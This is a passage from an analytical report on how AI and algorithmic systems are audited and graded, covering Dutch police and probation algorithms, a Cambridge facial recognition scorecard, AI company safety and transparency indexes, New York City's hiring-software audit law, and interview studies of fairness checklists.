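The minister's answers don't establish that the audit led to the closure of CAS, because the minister never mentions it in them. The minister does mention concerns from Amnesty International and others, which were part of the reason the police modified CAS several times over ten years. Until the end of 2022, according to the minister, CAS also used neighbourhood statistics such as income distribution and the make-up of the population. The police stopped using these in the year of the audit, possibly because of it. But the EU's AI Act arrived between the audit and the closure, and a system with doubtful benefits would have been an obvious candidate for closure anyway. Crediting the audit would require more direct evidence, such as an internal police document that cites it as a reason, or a comparison with similar police systems that nobody audited.

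Another Dutch algorithm was stopped more quickly. OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026) reports that the probation service suspended OXREC, which estimates the risk that someone will reoffend, after an official investigation found errors in its formulas and data that had led it to underestimate risks. The link between finding and action is much clearer here. The kind of finding may have helped, since it is hard to keep using a formula after someone has shown that it is wrong, whereas a failure to check for bias can be debated for years.

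### The systems nobody had audited

Nine algorithms are a small part of what the Dutch government uses. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI, and they listed 433 systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were still experimental. Most organisations (88%) used no more than three, while the police had 23. According to Dutch News (2024), 82 of the systems in use had a role in regulation or compliance, where a mistake can easily affect a citizen.

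For more than half of the systems, the organisations said that they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The survey relied on the organisations' own answers, so it may have missed systems that nobody thought of as AI, or risk assessments that the respondent didn't know about. The Court also found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. One obvious incentive is that the AI Act places extra duties on high-risk systems.

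Only 5% of the 433 systems, about 22, were in the public Algorithm Register. The Court could ask about the rest, but a journalist or a patients' group would have had trouble finding out that most of them existed.

### The Cambridge scorecard

Radiya-Dixit (2022), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, designed a scorecard that lets outsiders judge how police in England and Wales use facial recognition, which compares a person's face with a watchlist of known faces. Radiya-Dixit, then a visiting fellow at Cambridge, started from the British government's guidance on AI and data, added questions from case law and research, and revised the draft after speaking to 35 people from the police, government, universities and campaign groups.

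The scorecard has 41 yes/no questions in four sections:

- **Legal standards** (19 questions). Are there clear and limited criteria for who can be on the watchlist? Do the police rule out using the technology to identify peaceful protesters?
- **Technical reliability** (5). Before using the system, did the police evaluate its performance across demographic groups, in realistic conditions, and publish the results?
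- **Human decision-making** (8). Does a transparent evaluation show that officers review matches reliably? Can people who suffer harm take part in an investigation?
- **Expertise and oversight** (9). Is there an independent ethics committee, and can it veto the project?

A yes earns 1 point and a no earns 0, with no partial credit. An answer that is unknown or not public also earns 0. Each answer comes with an explanation.

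In the summer of 2022, Radiya-Dixit applied the scorecard to three deployments. South Wales Police used live facial recognition, which scans a crowd in real time, between 2017 and 2019. London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of the same technology between 2016 and 2019. Between December 2021 and March 2022, South Wales Police tried a phone app that let officers photograph someone and search for a match. The police described all three deployments as trials, but they used the systems on real people. The report scores each subsection separately, and the totals below are the sums of those scores.

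| | South Wales, live | Metropolitan Police, live | South Wales, phone app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards (out of 19) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Technical reliability (out of 5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human decision-making (out of 8) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Expertise and oversight (out of 9) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total (out of 41) | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The scorecard has no numerical pass mark, but Radiya-Dixit concludes that all three deployments failed to meet minimum ethical and legal standards. Their scores were so low that they would fail under almost any pass mark.

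The explanations are more useful than the totals because they identify specific gaps that the force could close, or at least be asked about. South Wales Police used the live system at a peaceful protest against the arms trade, and its impact assessment did not consider whether this might discourage people from protesting. Its ethics committee was part of the force, and 63% of those attending the meetings belonged to the force. The phone app searched every custody photo the force held, however minor the offence, including photos of people who had not been convicted.

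Adding up the points has the weakness of any compensatory score, which is that points on some questions can make up for failing others. Radiya-Dixit notes that courts apply the tests in human rights law in order, so if police use of the technology has no adequate legal basis, a court need not ask whether it was necessary. The scorecard still gives points for the later questions. In principle, a force could score 38 out of 41 without any clear limits on whom it searches for, where it searches or who receives the data.

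### Why the measure matters

The most instructive part of the report is a small piece of arithmetic. Suppose a facial recognition system scans a crowd of 10,000 people and produces ten matches, of which seven are wrong. There are two ways to describe its accuracy:

- False positive rate = wrong matches ÷ people scanned = 7 ÷ 10,000 = 0.07%
- Precision = correct matches ÷ all matches = 3 ÷ 10 = 30%

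A police force could truthfully say that its system wrongly matches fewer than one person in a thousand, even though an officer who acts on a match would usually stop the wrong person. The false positive rate looks good mainly because almost nobody in the crowd is on the watchlist. The system would pass a checklist item that requires only an error rate below 0.1%, but fail one that requires most matches to be correct.

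Precision can also mislead, because it depends on who is in the crowd. Suppose the same software scans another 10,000 people and again makes seven wrong matches, but more wanted people walk past and it correctly matches 21 of them. Its precision is now 21 out of 28, or 75%, although the software is no better. Neither measure shows how many wanted people the system missed. To measure that, the police have to send known people past the camera and count how often the system recognises them. A checklist item on accuracy should therefore require all three measures and the kind of place where the police took them.

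In the real deployments, precision, which the report defines as the share of matches that officers confirmed as correct, was 24% in South Wales and 19% in London. The software may have been right somewhat more often, since some correct matches may not have been confirmed. An officer looks at each match before anyone is stopped. Among the matches that officers accepted and then checked with the person, 69% were correct in South Wales and 36% in London, so even after human review, officers in London had the wrong person more often than not.

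The Metropolitan Police later pointed to high accuracy in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Radiya-Dixit objects that those tests used standardised, high-quality photographs, while the police were filming people in the street.

### Does a court ruling validate the scorecard?

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled, in a case brought by Cardiff resident Ed Bridges, that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The court based its ruling on three failings: there was no clear guidance on where the police could use the system or whom they could put on a watchlist, the data protection impact assessment was deficient, and the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software had a racial or gender bias. The same deployment scored 3 out of 41 on the scorecard.

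The scorecard's agreement with the ruling is less impressive than it looks, because Radiya-Dixit based the questions partly on that ruling. The legal section draws on the case directly, and the technical section relies on standards the court set. She also revised some of the questions after trying them on the three deployments.

The scorecard's agreement with the court is also incomplete. The Court of Appeal rejected one of Bridges's main arguments and accepted that the interference with his privacy was proportionate, while the scorecard gives the deployment 0 out of 3 for necessity and proportionality. The scorecard measures what the police had demonstrated in advance, so the zero does not flatly contradict the ruling, but a reader who took it as a prediction of the court's view would have been wrong.

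The ruling supports the scorecard's choice of topics much more than its scores. Judges thought that limits on watchlists and checks for bias mattered enough to decide a case, so a scorecard without them would have had a serious gap. But the Metropolitan Police got a lower total than the force that lost in court, and researchers at the University of Essex concluded only that its trials would probably be unlawful if anyone challenged them. A better test would be to score several deployments before judges or regulators examine them and see whether the low scorers do worse. The test should also include a deployment that scores well, because if every deployment fails, the scorecard can't be used to distinguish careful forces from careless ones.

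Radiya-Dixit openly supports a ban on police facial recognition in public places, and the report states that a good score should not give a force permission to use the technology. Her views do not make the findings wrong, and others can check them using the published explanations. But some questions leave room for judgement, such as whether criteria are "clear", and the report gives only one set of marks for each deployment. She expects yes/no scoring to make different auditors more consistent. Having someone from a police force score the same three cases would be an easy way to test this.

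### When the documents are missing

An outside auditor who gives 0 points for an unknown answer is grading both what the police did and what they published. The Metropolitan Police evaluated its software for bias but kept the results private. South Wales Police tested the phone app before using it and found no evidence of bias, but did not publish the demographic make-up of the test data. Both forces scored 0, the same mark that a force that had never considered bias would have got.

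Part of this is intentional. Nine of the 41 questions ask whether the police have published something, and Radiya-Dixit wants the results to reflect how open they are with the public. The rule also removes any incentive to leave answers unknown, but it makes a low score ambiguous. South Wales Police released more documents about the phone app than about its earlier live system, so some of the rise from 3 points to 7 may reflect the extra documents rather than better conduct.

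The problem is partly in the wording. A question such as "have police evaluated and published" the system's performance gives a point only if police have done both. Splitting it would show whether a force had failed to test its system or had merely failed to release the results. The assessor could also use three marks, "met", "not met" and "not public", and then ask the force about everything in the third group, since even a refusal to answer would be informative.

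Radiya-Dixit warns that officers may not follow a published policy. Outsiders can observe a live deployment in the street, but not a search of old CCTV footage, which happens in an office. The Dutch auditors could examine contracts and access controls that outsiders would not see, which is how they found that the passport agency lacked control over its supplier.

### Police facial recognition since 2022

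British police do not have to respond to a university's scorecard, and the ban it called for was not imposed. One of the gaps it identified has narrowed, however. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, published a test of the live system that the two forces were using. At the forces' usual setting, the test found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups. At more permissive settings, the software wrongly matched Black people more often. A checklist item on bias would therefore have to specify the setting as well as the software. There is little reason to credit the scorecard for the test, since the Court of Appeal had told the police to look into bias two years before the scorecard was published.

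The legal gap lasted longer. Radiya-Dixit had found that no law specifically authorised the police to use facial recognition, and that they relied on general powers and a mix of other legislation. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework. In January 2026, before the outcome was known, the government announced that it would increase the number of live facial recognition vans from 10 to 50.

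### Z-Inspection in Copenhagen

Z-Inspection, which Roberto Zicari and colleagues described in 2021, is based on the same seven EU requirements as ALTAI but does not use them as a form to fill in. A team of experts from different fields first checks for conflicts of interest and agrees on what to examine. The team then works through scenarios that describe how particular people use the system in a particular place and what might go wrong. The experts note their concerns in their own words before matching them to the EU requirements. Finally, they discuss conflicts between values and make recommendations.

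In *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021), Zicari and colleagues assessed a system in use at Copenhagen's emergency call centre. The software listens to calls and alerts the dispatcher when it suspects a cardiac arrest. Every minute matters, and callers often don't realise what is happening. The assessment team included philosophers, social scientists and policymakers as well as technical, legal and medical experts.

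Unlike most systems in these audits, this one had been tested in a randomised trial, which found that dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers who didn't. A checklist item on accuracy might not have revealed this, because the software itself was good at detecting cardiac arrests. The team considered whether dispatchers were reluctant to trust alerts that came without reasons, and recommended making the alerts easier to understand. It also asked how well the system worked for callers with strong accents or limited Danish, and recommended checking for differences.

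These recommendations fit the system better than the "stop button" that ALTAI's web tool suggested to the Norwegian marketplace. But producing them took a large group of specialists, and the call centre was free to ignore them. The method is also hard to repeat exactly, like the open interviews at AstraZeneca, and because it does not produce a simple score, disagreement between two teams is difficult to measure.

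## What public grades and mandatory audits changed

The emergency call centre in Copenhagen could ignore its assessors' advice with few consequences. A company has more reason to act if a published grade ranks it below its competitors, or if a city can fine it for not having an audit. Two projects have graded AI companies repeatedly, one since 2023 and the other since 2024, and New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023. Researchers can therefore compare what organisations did earlier and later, but why they changed is much harder to tell.

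### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on how responsibly they develop and release their systems. The institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. They used company documents, news reports, safety test results and a survey, which five of the nine companies completed.

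Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Each expert read the evidence for the domains they knew about and gave every company a letter grade in each. The letters correspond to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

| Company | Score, summer 2026 | Grade | Grade, winter 2025 |
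|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

No company did better than a C+, and three failed. Companies with the same letter can have quite different scores: xAI and Mistral both have an F, but xAI's score is closer to Alibaba Cloud's than to Mistral's. OpenAI has a C in the index's table and a C+ in the text. The C fits the other grades better, because the institute seems to have rounded every score down, and OpenAI's 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+.

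In the overall grade, high grades in some domains can offset low grades in others. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing, for example, helps offset its D+ for existential safety, the domain about controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The experts also decided for themselves how much each indicator within a domain mattered. Readers can't check how much the experts disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

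A few indicators have little to do with how a company runs its systems. One is whether the company completed the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could manage its current systems carefully and still oppose that ban.

### Comparing one edition with the next

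The Future of Life Institute published its earlier editions in November 2024, July 2025 and December 2025, and the first covered only six companies. Eight companies appear in both of the latest editions. Between those editions, Meta's grade rose, four companies' grades fell, and three stayed the same.

Meta may have improved more in response to regulators than to its public grade. It climbed from sixth place to fourth, and the index praises it for publishing a more detailed safety framework, a document on how a company will identify and control serious risks. The index also notes that several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached.

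The falls in grades are just as hard to explain. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use of their AI. Both belong to the current-harms domain, in which xAI got an F. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. xAI's conduct may have got worse, or the new indicators may have captured conduct that the old ones would have missed. For the first time, xAI also failed to return the survey, and the panel had a new member.

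Nobody outside the panel can recalculate the grades without the two new indicators, because each reviewer gave one grade for the whole domain. Next time, the institute could ask each reviewer for two grades, one with any new indicators and one without.

Grading has not stopped companies from backing away from promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their AI approached certain danger limits. Anthropic still got the highest grade of the nine companies in the institute's index, the same C+ as before. The companies might have weakened their pledges further without the index, but there is no way to observe what they would have done without being graded.

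### The transparency index: up, then down

The Foundation Model Transparency Index leaves less to the graders' discretion. Researchers from Stanford and other universities grade companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what the companies disclose, with one point for each yes. The indicators include whether a company has said where its main model's training data came from, which risks it tested for, and how many people use its products.

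For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information on ten companies, scored it, and let the companies contest the scores before publication. The scores ranged from 12 to 54. In *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, one of the project's leaders hoped that the comparison would motivate companies to improve. The table uses figures from Wan and colleagues to show what happened next.

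| Year | Companies | Average | Highest score | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers' own search |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, a search for the other six |

Companies told the public more in 2024, releasing new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. If each of those disclosures earned a point, the average score would have been about 41 without them, not far above the previous year's 37. All eight companies graded in both years improved, by 19 points on average, so the higher average was not only the result of adding companies that were more open. The new information ranged from substantial, such as how much computing power a company had used to train its model, to modest, such as statements that a company had not used human labour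 to create training data.

The drop in 2025 has several possible causes. The researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them stricter, according to the website of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also cautions that the new criteria should be kept in mind. The researchers also scored four companies for the first time, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, tied for last place with 14 points.

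The newcomers can't account for the whole drop in scores, because many of the companies graded in both years also lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The researchers had to find the information themselves for six companies, including Mistral and Anthropic, so these two may have lost some points because they didn't provide a report.

The best evidence of a real decline comes from questions that hardly changed. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, although it was still among the top three companies overall. Keeping a core set of questions unchanged and reporting their average separately would make it much easier to tell real declines from the effects of a harder test.

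### Did companies disclose more because of the grades?

There is a good argument that public grades led companies to disclose new information in 2024. Companies put this information in reports they wrote to answer the index's questions, and Wan and colleagues report that they set up internal procedures for preparing them. It's hard to believe that all of this would have appeared in the same form without the index.

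However, the researchers changed two things at once. In 2023 they graded what they could find, and in 2024 they also asked the companies for information. Some companies might have answered an ungraded questionnaire just as fully.

Customers and regulators may also have influenced the scores. Companies that mainly sell to businesses score consistently higher than those that mainly sell to the public, possibly because business customers ask more questions before they buy. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI score slightly higher than those that did not. Companies that prepare their own reports also score considerably higher, but a company that already cares about openness is more likely to prepare one.

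A stronger test would ask companies about many topics but grade only a random selection of those topics. If companies became more open on the graded topics than on the rest, the influence of customers and regulators would be unlikely to explain the difference.

The 2025 results suggest that any effect of the grades is limited or doesn't last. Among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, Meta scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one, which would explain why five of them ranked in the middle. If so, grading might persuade a company to publish only enough to avoid a very low rank.

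The index may have had more influence through lawmakers. According to Wan and colleagues, the 2023 edition contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models. A legal duty to disclose also applies to companies that don't care about their rank.

### Why a company's grade is not a system's grade

Both indexes grade companies, not the ethics of one system in use. The transparency index gives a point for disclosing carbon emissions, whether they are high or low. The Safety Index combines test results for a company's models with its plans, legal structure and whistleblower protections. A hospital choosing between two chatbots could learn from these grades how open or well prepared the makers are, but not how either chatbot would treat patients.

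Gray Swan's "Frontier Hazard Tracker", from December 2026, is based on how AI models behave. A company with an F on the Safety Index could have a model that behaves better than one from a company with a C+, without either grade being wrong. The F might be for having no safety framework, which matters in an emergency but may not affect how the company's current model answers questions. Evidence collection for the Safety Index also ended on 3 June, and either company could have replaced its model by December.

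Such a mismatch would show that a company's grade is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves. The better-behaved model might still be unsafe when people use it in ways the tests did not cover. Agreement between the two rankings would be mildly reassuring, but a rich company might do well on both only because it can afford more staff.

The Safety Index already contains a milder mismatch. Reviewers found that Alibaba Cloud did better than expected on safety benchmarks and gave it a C- for current harms. But it got an F for risk assessment because it offered little evidence of how it looks for dangerous abilities in its models.

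### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closer to grading a system in use. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Every year, an independent auditor must calculate how the software's results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the software. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

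The main statistic is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a selection method may disadvantage a group. This threshold, known as the four-fifths rule, is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination.

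Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although the figure might help an applicant sue under another law. As a checklist, the law specifies the question and the evidence but doesn't define a good answer.

Some software scores applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scored above the median, which may not be the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The published ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

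### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

Nobody knows how many of the 95% of employers for which no audit was found needed one, so the figure doesn't show how many broke the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. The law applies only if they rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. If no audit can be found, the employer might not use such software, might consider itself exempt, might have hidden the report in an obscure part of its website, or might be breaking the law. The paper calls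 this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether such an employer has complied.

Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. The maximum fine for not complying is $547,500 a year by the paper's calculation, while a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer whose audit found a low impact ratio might prefer to risk the fine. The published audits may therefore make hiring software look fairer than it is.

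### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports after hundreds of hours of searching. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data so that others can check the results.

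Fifty-three percent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An earlier study of 13 reports found that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Both findings can be true because an audit contains many ratios and is counted in the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

The most common gap was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios, which can distort the results. If the earlier example had 20 more applicants of unknown sex, and all were women the software rejected, it would have advanced 40 of 120 women, and the impact ratio would drop from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 20 were women the software advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.

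Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They concede that this case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still enough to make a published pass uncertain.

The results of other audits had little connection to the employer. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The law also allows test data when there are too few real cases, and 16% of the reports used it. One audit used applicant scores from a random number generator. Random scores will usually be similar for every large group, even if the software is unfair.

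It was hard to tell from the legally required yearly audits whether hiring tools were becoming fairer. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a ratio had changed because the vendor had improved the software or because different people had applied. Some employers and auditors had also posted the new report at the old web address, which removed the earlier results from public view.

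### One problem or at least 17?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's summary of the audit, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

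The department examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same material and found at least 17 potential cases. The comparison is not a proper measure of inter-rater agreement, because the 17 were not confirmed violations and one company may have had several. But the gap is too wide to dismiss as disagreement over a few borderline cases.

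The state auditors blamed the department's methods. The department did not use its formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews or consult the city's technology office.

The department also relied on complaints, but when state auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place.

According to DLA Piper, the department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints correctly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask for interviews and demonstrations of the software. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts these bias audits, and DLA Piper advises employers on complying with the law. Both firms may be right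 that enforcement will become stronger, but they stand to gain if employers expect it to.

The department has more resources than it did during the period the Comptroller examined. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. Sam Levine, the commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

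WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, pricing software and customer-service chatbots, all of which its briefing treats as possible targets for the department. More staff and a new commissioner make better enforcement possible, but they don't show that employers' audits have improved. The Comptroller could check whether they have by reviewing the same 32 companies again.

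### The case for publishing, and the objections

Lawmakers and graders rely on similar reasoning. *Null Compliance* explains the theory behind Local Law 144: applicants can avoid employers with unfair software, so employers and vendors have a reason to choose fairer software, and auditors gain experience with a new kind of work. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation and an effort to combat hiring discrimination. Though weak, the law produced more than a hundred public audits, which gave researchers much more material to criticise than they would otherwise have had.

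For the theory to work, however, applicants have to find the audit, understand an impact ratio and be able to afford to turn down the job. They may ask for a different selection process, but the employer usually doesn't have to offer one.

The easiest objection to document is that compliance can be in form only. An audit of randomly generated scores looks much like a real one to an applicant who sees only the summary table. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit by that firm with a failing result. The public indexes have a milder version of this weakness. A company can earn points for publishing a policy, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims.

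The effect of **opting out** is harder to judge. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using hiring software even though the city was not enforcing the law. Applicants could benefit if a careful recruiter replaced biased software. But a recruiter could also be more biased than the software, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for decisions made by human recruiters. A drop in the use of hiring software would therefore be a poor measure of the law's success.

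**The effect on applicants** is unknown. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Published impact ratios can't show which is true, because they come only from employers that chose to publish and there are no comparable figures from before July 2023.

Researchers could measure the effect of a law like New York's Local Law 144 by sending employers pairs of fictional applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, and counting the replies. They would do this in New York and in similar cities without such a law, both before and after it took effect. If the gap in replies shrank more in New York than elsewhere, the law probably helped. It is too late to collect the "before" data for Local Law 144, but a city planning a similar law could start now.

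## What users of checklists report

Published grades and audits show little about what happens when a team fills in a checklist. Researchers have therefore interviewed people who use checklists, such as engineers, product managers, consultants and auditors. Their accounts are good evidence about why a team takes a question seriously or ignores it, but much weaker evidence that checklists improve AI systems.

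### A fairness checklist designed with its users

The best-known study of this kind is *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, by Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020). The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They held 14 interviews to ask how teams already dealt with fairness. They also ran 27 workshops, where participants suggested changes to a draft and marked the items that would be easy or hard for their team.

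At most of these companies, fairness was not an official part of the work. One software engineer said that somebody occasionally noticed a problem and talked it over with colleagues until they found a fix. People who raised concerns more often than that worried about their careers, and one described being the "annoying squeaky wheel".

Many participants hoped a checklist would give them a legitimate reason to speak up, while others didn't know what to ask. Several compared the checklist to the "big red button" in software security and wanted everyone to be able to press it without being seen as a troublemaker. Participants also wanted a shared process, because tasks outside the official process are dropped first when time is short.

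They feared most that colleagues would tick the boxes and believe they had guaranteed fairness. One product manager predicted that teams would game any item with a numerical target. Others expected engineers to look for a purely technical fix to a problem that was partly social.

Participants also wanted the questions to come at existing pauses in their work, along with worked examples and the freedom to adapt the list. Many thought a checklist would fail unless senior leaders made fairness a priority. Some wanted fairness to be one of the metrics the company used to judge its teams. One imagined a vice-president reviewing a list of product managers every quarter, each marked green, yellow or red.

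The final checklist covers six stages, from the first idea to changes after launch. Participants expected the last stage to be especially difficult. Their teams typically tracked a live product's speed, revenue and number of users, but not its fairness, even when they had tested for fairness before launch. So a council that asks its supplier for last year's error rates by group may find that nobody has calculated them.

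The fear of gaming makes it harder to turn such a checklist into a grade. Madaio and colleagues set no thresholds and had each team define its own fairness criteria. This is a sensible way to start a discussion, but two teams could complete every item using very different criteria, so an assessor would have to add common thresholds.

### Adapting the list to one product

Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, used the same checklist to study how teams fit a general list to their own product. They interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each and asked them to adapt the checklist while thinking aloud. Only three had used it before, so many answers describe what people expected to do.

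A manager of data scientists on health projects added checklist items on protecting patients' information. Other participants wanted to regroup the questions or attach them to an existing privacy review, since staff were already tired of reviews. The researchers warn that fairness could get lost in a review designed for privacy.

Turning a checklist question into a task was harder. One participant loved the item about who would gain or lose power because of the system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?"

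Working through the list together gave teams a shared vocabulary. The health manager's team discussed early on whether its model should include race or gender. The team needed them to measure whether the model affected groups differently, though leaving them out might seem fairer. When the subject came up again, the manager could refer to that conversation instead of starting over. Another participant thought that professionals who had done the exercise a few times would be more alert to such problems, and that this mattered more than the completed form.

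Participants expected product managers to adapt the checklist, however, but didn't know who should decide whether an item was complete or whether a project could go ahead. One participant wanted a trained adviser to review the answers, but most thought their team had nobody with enough expertise.

Adapting a checklist also makes completed versions harder to compare, as with ALTAI, so an assessor should ask for the original list and a reason for every deletion.

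### What users said a data ethics canvas changed

The Data Ethics Canvas, published by the British non-profit the Open Data Institute, is a single page of questions about a project that uses data. The questions cover the sources of the data, the people affected, the likely harms and the plans for dealing with them. For *Brokering Ethics*, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl conducted interviews in early 2025 with 22 people who had used the canvas at some point since June 2021. Most had used it on their own projects or helped other organisations use it, which makes the study more realistic than a test with an invented task.

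All of them said the canvas had helped to identify ethical issues. Some also described what happened next:

- Two said it had helped to stop a project by showing that it was too risky.
- Five said it had allowed projects to go ahead, because people saw ways to deal with their concerns.
- Two kept a written set of problems and referred to it in later decisions.
- One added items to the project's list of risks.
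- One used it to persuade senior staff to take ethics more seriously, which led to compulsory ethics activities and strict requirements to act on concerns.

The projects that went ahead are the hardest to interpret. A team may have found and fixed a real problem, or a pleasant discussion may have made everyone feel better about a bad idea. It isn't possible to tell which from the interviews, because the researchers chose not to ask for details of specific projects, which organisations are reluctant to share.

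When change didn't happen, the usual reason was a lack of follow-up. People who ran workshops with the canvas often didn't know whether the organisation had acted on the results, and nobody had formally evaluated them. Several found that a workshop of one to three hours was too short to agree on what to do. Groups that did agree still needed someone with the authority to carry out the plan. Nearly all the users had worked only with people inside the organisation, so the people affected by a project rarely had a say.

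Many participants liked the canvas because it was short, colourful and undemanding. It has questions instead of instructions, which helped them avoid imposing anything on colleagues or clients. Worth and colleagues suggest that a more complex or confrontational version might have appealed to fewer people. But an undemanding page is also easy to ignore after the meeting, and some participants had to create their own versions with compulsory next steps.

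### What auditors have, and what they lack

Professional auditors have many checklists to choose from. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 audit tools, including software, databases and written guides. They also interviewed 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including some who audited their own employer's systems and some who investigated other organisations. The table shows what the tools were for, and its numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools had more than one purpose.

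| Purpose | Tools |
|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Measuring or explaining how a system performs | 116 |
| Finding systems to audit and harms to investigate | 43 |
| Collecting data independently | 42 |
| Campaigning for change after an audit | 13 |
| Getting access to models or data through their operators | 12 |
| Communicating the results | 2 |

The tools for setting standards included 41 checklists and other self-assessments, yet auditors struggled to find a suitable one. Some lists were too vague to use. Others focused on fairness, so auditors who also wanted to examine privacy or transparency had to combine several tools. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, in which only 7% used a standard framework for the whole audit.

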